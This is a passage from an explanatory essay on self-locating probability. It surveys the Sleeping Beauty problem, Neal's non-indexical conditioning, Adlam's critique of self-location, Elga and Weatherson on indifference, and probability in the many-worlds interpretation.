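In the last row, Beauty is certain every time she wakes that it is Monday. Philosophers called double halfers think her credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Most of them also think that, before she learns this, she should give Tuesday a probability above zero. The table shows that ordinary probabilities can't meet both conditions, so philosophers who want both have to change the definition of conditional probability.

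Barlow proves that the three principles are compatible only when every world that contains observers contains the same number of them. One example is a program that is certain to run in two rooms. He also shows that when wakings happen in sequence, as Beauty's do, equivalent information amounts to assigning future random events their known chances.

A puzzle by John Pittard seems to show a drawback of giving up equivalent information. Four people go to sleep, and the experimenters pick one of them at random as the "Waker". During the night they wake the Waker three times, each time with a different one of the others, and everyone forgets each waking. Suppose that Ann wakes and finds Bea awake, so one of them is the Waker. By symmetry each should think the chances are even, and thirding gives the same answer. Under halfing, Ann's prior probability of 1/4 for being the Waker is split among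 three wakings, only one of them with Bea. If Bea is the Waker, Ann wakes only once, so the whole 1/4 for Bea goes to that waking. Ann therefore gives herself 1/4 and Bea 3/4, while Bea gives herself 1/4 and Ann 3/4, and they go on disagreeing however long they talk. Pittard accepts this result, but it's hard to see why anyone who wants a credence to be a forecast should accept it.

Thirding also has a well-known problem. If two theories of the universe are equally plausible but one implies a trillion times as many observers, thirding makes that theory a trillion times as probable. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" would then keep believing it despite almost any experimental result against it, since the experiment is more likely to be mistaken. Barlow considers this problem less immediate than the ones for halfing.

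In another of Barlow's examples, both rules change an observer's opinion, but at different stages. Suppose that life exists on 1% of the planets in a near zone, and on either 1% or 97% of those in an equally large far zone, with equal chances. By halfing, an observer who doesn't know her zone gives the sparse far zone a probability of 1/2. If she learns that she lives in the near zone, her probability jumps to 0.98, although she seems to have learned nothing about the far zone. Anyone who finds this jump absurd has to accept the thirder's starting probability of 0.02, which is low because a sparse far zone means fewer observers. The same discovery then raises the thirder's probability to 1/2.

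The framework doesn't determine which principles to accept. In the 2024 version, Barlow reported that betting arguments support equivalent information, but by 2025 he thought neither bets nor long-run frequencies gave a clear answer. The 2024 version replaces Beauty with identical robots that run the same program and receive a fresh memory chip every day. It leaves open whether running two such robots at once is the same problem as running one twice.

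To calculate credences, the model also requires the chance that each location contains an observer. The coin determines this chance for Beauty, while the absent-minded driver's own strategy determines it for him. His credences therefore still depend on his strategy, but not on his preferences.

### Evidence without "I" or "now"

The statistician Radford Neal thinks most of the trouble comes from including words like "I" in the evidence. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he recommends that people condition on every detail they remember and perceive, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists".

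The result can depend on how much detail you condition on. Suppose an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely, and puts them in separate rooms. You toss a coin three times and record heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as probable as one. That can't be right, because you would have reached the same conclusion from any other sequence. If you also include your age, hair colour and taste in food, the chance that a given subject matches your description is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly 20 times as large with 20 subjects as with one. You get the same factor of 20 by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

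Beauty's wakings differ in small ways too. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Let ε be the chance that a given waking has exactly the details she now notices, and suppose that the wakings are independent in this respect. After heads, such a waking occurs with probability ε. After tails, it occurs with probability 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². Her credence in heads is therefore

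ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε),

which is almost exactly 1/3 when ε is tiny. Neal gets the thirder's answer without counting wakings or choosing a reference class. He objects to reference classes because deciding who counts as one of us is an ethical judgement, and such a judgement shouldn't affect beliefs about matters of fact.

A result of Barlow's explains the agreement, although he doesn't discuss Neal's proposal. If no two observers can perceive the same thing, conditioning on "some observer sees this" gives the same credences as Barlow's thirding measure. If two observers might see the same thing, this conditioning can give badly wrong credences. Barlow criticises a cosmological model by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki on these grounds. Suppose a universe has 1,000 cycles, almost all of them inhabited. One theory says that every cycle is red and another that only one is, and they are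 equally likely beforehand. We see red. Conditioning on the fact that somebody sees red leaves both theories at about 1/2, whereas conditioning on what we see in our own cycle lowers the probability of the second theory to 1/1,001.

The formula for Beauty has a related defect. Before she notices any detail, ε is 1 and her credence in heads is 1/2. If she then sees a red or green screen, like the program in the earlier example, her credence falls to 2/5 whichever colour she sees. She could have predicted this fall, which ordinary conditioning doesn't allow because her credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. The averaging rule fails here because the events overlap, since after tails she may see red at one waking and green at the other.

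For a person, this stage ends by the time they notice the fly. Neal doubts that two human wakings could ever be exactly alike, and he restricts his method to universes too small to contain two observers with the same memories. But the program in two rooms receives the same input in both, so ε stays at 1. When a coin decides the number of rooms, Neal's method gives the halfer's probability for the coin. It gives no probability for being in the first room, because it excludes claims like "I am in the first room".

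Neal also supports 1/3 with a story that involves no forgetting. A sailor visits two ports, and in each there is a woman who would like to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he has a child only with the one whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are a child of his and haven't seen the guidebook either. Your mother had an even chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Your mother would reason the same way. This argument is convincing, but it depends on you and your mother both being able to identify her by the city she lives in, and exact copies have no such fact to identify them.

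### Different questions with different answers

Armstrong at first held that probabilities of this kind have no correct values and that only decisions do. He later concluded that they have correct values, but that people had been asking several questions as if they were one. In his example, a fair process creates either a small universe containing one copy of you or a large universe containing many copies. Each copy then sees a long series of independent random bits, after which the universe ends and the process starts again. With ten copies in the large universe, the frequencies over many repetitions are:

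| Question | Long-run answer | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all versions of me are in large universes? | 10/11, or about 0.91 | Thirding |
| What share of the universes that contain a version of me are large? | 1/2 | Halfing |
| What share of the universes that contain an exact copy of me as I am now are large? | 0.50 before any bits, 0.67 after one, 0.91 after ten | Neal's |

All three frequencies are facts about the repeated process, but the questions have drawbacks. The answer to the second depends on who counts as a version of me, and "an exact copy of me as I am now" means something different after every bit. According to Armstrong, decision theory avoids the problem because an agent's aims determine which question is relevant, just as whether Beauty valued the total or the average determined the price she would pay for a ticket.

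This seems to explain why the debate went on so long, but Beauty still has to decide which frequency her credence should match.

The contributor who had used the penny example suggested using experience to decide between thirding and halfing. If he remembered many experiments with copies, and the frequencies matched one of the two to ten decimal places, he would value his copies accordingly. He speculated that anyone whose universe allows copying already has such memories, because tiny copying events must be happening all the time.

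Beauty's case shows the difficulty with this idea, which is attractive because it treats the question as empirical. Suppose she goes through the experiment 1,000 times. If the drug permanently erases the Monday waking whenever the coin lands tails, she will remember one waking per experiment, about half of them after heads. If the researchers restore the lost memories at the end, she will remember about 1,500 wakings, a third of them after heads. The proportion therefore depends on which memories the researchers let her keep. Someone made a similar point in the discussion of selfish preferences, that once copies can merge, the chance of seeing something can differ from the chance of remembering it.

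Copies that keep all their memories face another problem. Suppose a machine turns an agent into ten copies, shows nine of them a blue screen and one a red screen, and then puts every copy through the same process twice more. Of the 1,000 resulting copies, 729 remember only blue and one remembers only red. That one copy has the wrong idea of how the machine works. We can call it unlucky only if we count every copy equally, but we were supposed to use the copies' memories to decide whether to count them equally.

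### Whether anything fixes the probability of being one copy

The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam thinks that no further evidence could help, because there is no further fact for it to be about. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that are usually given one name. Someone who wakes without an alarm clock may wonder what time it is. She wakes at one particular time in each possible world, so she is unsure which world is actual, and biological processes determine the answer. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Self-locating uncertainty is pure if all the possibilities belong to a single world, as when someone knows that she has an exact duplicate and wonders which of the two she is. No process placed her in one body instead of the other, and she may know all the facts about the two bodies, which are the only facts there are.

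By this test, the sailor's child has only superficially self-locating uncertainty, while a program that is certain to run in two rooms has purely self-locating uncertainty. Sleeping Beauty's problem mixes the two kinds. Adlam sets mixed cases aside and says only that her thesis seems to favour the double halfers.

She argues that in pure cases a credence merely restates a goal. She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of a woman are asleep, and the experimenters have numbered them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed them so that their masses are proportional to their numbers. Each wakes and bets on her own number before she can find out her weight. If the aim is to maximize the number of winners, they should all bet on 1. If the aim is to maximize the winners' total mass, they should all bet on 10, since that copy has 10/18 of the mass. Caring about mass is eccentric, but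 no experiment could show that it leads to bad predictions.

The same thing happens if the aim is accuracy instead of money. Suppose an original and her clone each give credence p to being the original, and each is penalised by the square of her error. The penalty is (1 − p)² for the original and p² for the clone, and their average is lowest at p = 1/2. If the original's accuracy counts three times as much as the clone's, the weighted average is lowest at p = 3/4. In each case the choice of weights determines the best credence without any observation of the world. A rain forecaster, by contrast, may care more about accuracy today than next year, but she still has to find out how often it rains.

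Philosophers who think that rationality does fix pure credences usually appeal to a principle of indifference. Elga's 2004 version says that two situations in the same world deserve equal credence if the experiences in them are indistinguishable. Adlam replies that even ordinary indifference isn't a principle of pure reason. To work out how likely a dropped needle is to cross a crack in the floor, we could treat all angles as equally likely, or all vertical distances between the needle's ends, and the two assumptions give different answers. We choose between them by considering how people drop needles, and then we check. With duplicates we can't do either, because no process placed the agent in one of the bodies.

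David Builes has argued that unequal credences would force people with the same evidence to disagree, as the original and the clone do if each thinks she is probably the original. Adlam answers that such a disagreement is a fault only if there is a uniquely rational credence. Her position is consistent but radical, because it removes the support even for the 1/2 that halfers and thirders agree on in the two rooms.

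Elga had argued for his principle with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%. Now suppose that both wake whatever the result. By the same reasoning, each should consider "tails and I am the duplicate" nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". Each should also consider "tails and I am Al" nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al", because the coin doesn't affect who he is. Given tails, then, each should consider himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

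*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects the step at which the man who wakes alone keeps his 10% credence in heads. He knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so if he has no definite credence in being Al, he may lose his definite credence in heads too. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows nothing about horses and whose friend Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. When Jane hears that Mack has won, she learns that his die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and it's no longer clear that her credence that the die landed on 2 should be exactly 1/6.

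This relies on economists' distinction between risk, where there is good reason for a particular probability, and uncertainty, where there isn't. Weatherson represents uncertainty by a set of probability functions. Al and the duplicate can treat their situations alike by giving "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. With that range, the man who wakes alone gives heads a probability range of about 7% to 14%. Weatherson's approach rejects Cox's first assumption, that a single number measures plausibility, so Cox's theorem can't be used against it.

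Weatherson also shows that indifference causes problems when there are infinitely many copies. A villain makes endless duplicates of a woman called Morgan and erases each one's memory every fifty years, forever. Her left leg is marked with the number of her body and her right leg with the number of times she has lost her memory, but she can't see either number. If she learned that the left number was 57, she would be certain that the right number was larger, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are no larger than 57. If she learned the right number instead, she would be equally certain that the left one was larger. She knows this in advance, so she can't have any sensible opinion about which is larger before she learns either number.

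In this form the paradox doesn't affect the two-room case. For finite cases, the choice is between Elga's 10% and Weatherson's range. Oddly, the range implies that someone who knows a coin's chance, and has no evidence about which way it landed, can't simply state that chance. But to give Elga's figure, he must be sure that he learned nothing from waking, which requires already having a definite view about how likely he was to be the one who woke. Weatherson's position is also more moderate than Adlam's, since it still requires the agent to treat the two bodies alike.

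### When every outcome occurs

Nesov had said that observations lack natural probabilities "even in a deterministic world". In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the world is deterministic and every possible result of a measurement is observed. The state of the universe always changes according to one exact equation. When a physicist measures a particle whose spin could be up or down, the state develops two parts, called branches, that no longer affect each other in practice. She sees "up" in one branch and "down" in the other.

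Each branch has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is called the branch's weight. According to the Born rule, which experiments routinely confirm, the probability of a result is its weight. Everettians have to explain what this can be the probability of, given that both results occur, and why it should follow the weights and not the number of branches.

An example in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) shows why the number of branches is a poor guide to probability. Alice's device measures a particle, and "up" and "down" have weight 1/2 each. If the result is up, Bob's device measures another particle, which divides that branch into two with weight 1/4 each. Alice hasn't looked at her result yet. The Born rule gives "up" a probability of 1/2 both before and after Bob's measurement,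 but if Alice counts branches, her credence in "up" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nothing has happened to her own particle.

David Deutsch derived the Born rule from principles of rational choice in 1999, and David Wallace later did so too. Suppose a measurement has two results of equal weight, "up" and "down", and an agent can take a bet that pays on "up" or one that pays the same prize on "down". If she destroys all record of the result after the bet is settled, both bets lead to the same physical state, with the prize in one branch of weight 1/2 and no prize in the other. If she doesn't mind losing the record, she should value the bets equally. The argument extends to unequal weights by dividing heavier branches into parts of equal weight, provided she doesn't care about the division itself.

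The main objection is to that proviso. Someone might care how many successors she has, or care most about the heaviest ones, as in Albert's example. Huw Price objects more generally that rationality concerns how people pursue their preferences, not which ones they have. Even if the derivation succeeds, it gives only a rule for weighting consequences in choices. That may be all an agent needs to choose a strategy, but it isn't a probability with a meaning apart from choice.

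Hilary Greaves accepts this and gives up the idea that the agent is uncertain. Before the measurement, an agent who knows the theory knows that she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Greaves takes the weights to measure how much the agent should care about each successor, which is why they are called a caring measure. This fits what the agent knows and resembles the view of possible worlds that Dai leaned towards, but it has difficulty explaining how observations support the theory. If a physicist measures 1,000 particles, each with weight 0.9 for "up", and sees about 900 ups, she takes that as support for quantum mechanics. Some of her successors see about 500 instead, and caring less about them doesn't obviously explain why her own count is a reason to believe the theory.

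Sebens and Carroll restore the uncertainty by placing it after the branches have formed but before Alice looks. There is then an Alice in each branch, and neither knows which branch she is in. To find her credence, they assume that it depends only on the state of what she is asking about, not on the rest of the universe.

Suppose two screens record the same measurement, which has two branches of equal weight. In one branch the left screen shows a heart and the right screen a club, and in the other they show a diamond and a spade. If the right screen were wired the other way round, the heart would appear with the spade and the diamond with the club. The right screen's wiring is irrelevant to the left screen, so the heart has the same credence in both arrangements. The spade does too, for the same reason. After the rewiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so they must have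 the same credence. They therefore have the same credence in the original arrangement too, where they mark different branches, so the two branches are equally likely. The argument needs equal weights because otherwise the rewiring would change the spade's weight.

Adlam's criticism applies directly to this argument. Branching has the symmetry that Sebens and Carroll describe, but it produces both Alices, and no further process puts her in one branch. Adlam sees no reason why a symmetry of the branching should constrain Alice's credence about which branch she is in. In the needle case, a symmetry matters only if it belongs to the way the needle falls. The argument also depends on how the branching is described. The mathematics allows a description in which Alice doesn't divide until the result reaches her, so there is only one Alice before then and she has no location to be uncertain about.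 Sebens and Carroll assume instead that she divides earlier.

Using a stronger version of their principle, Sebens and Carroll also conclude that ordinary copies with no quantum weights deserve equal credence, so the program would assign 1/2 to each room. But an agent can assign credence to a branch only after the branching. If Alice knows the full quantum state beforehand, she has nothing to be uncertain about when she chooses a strategy for both results, and they have to give separate rules for that choice.
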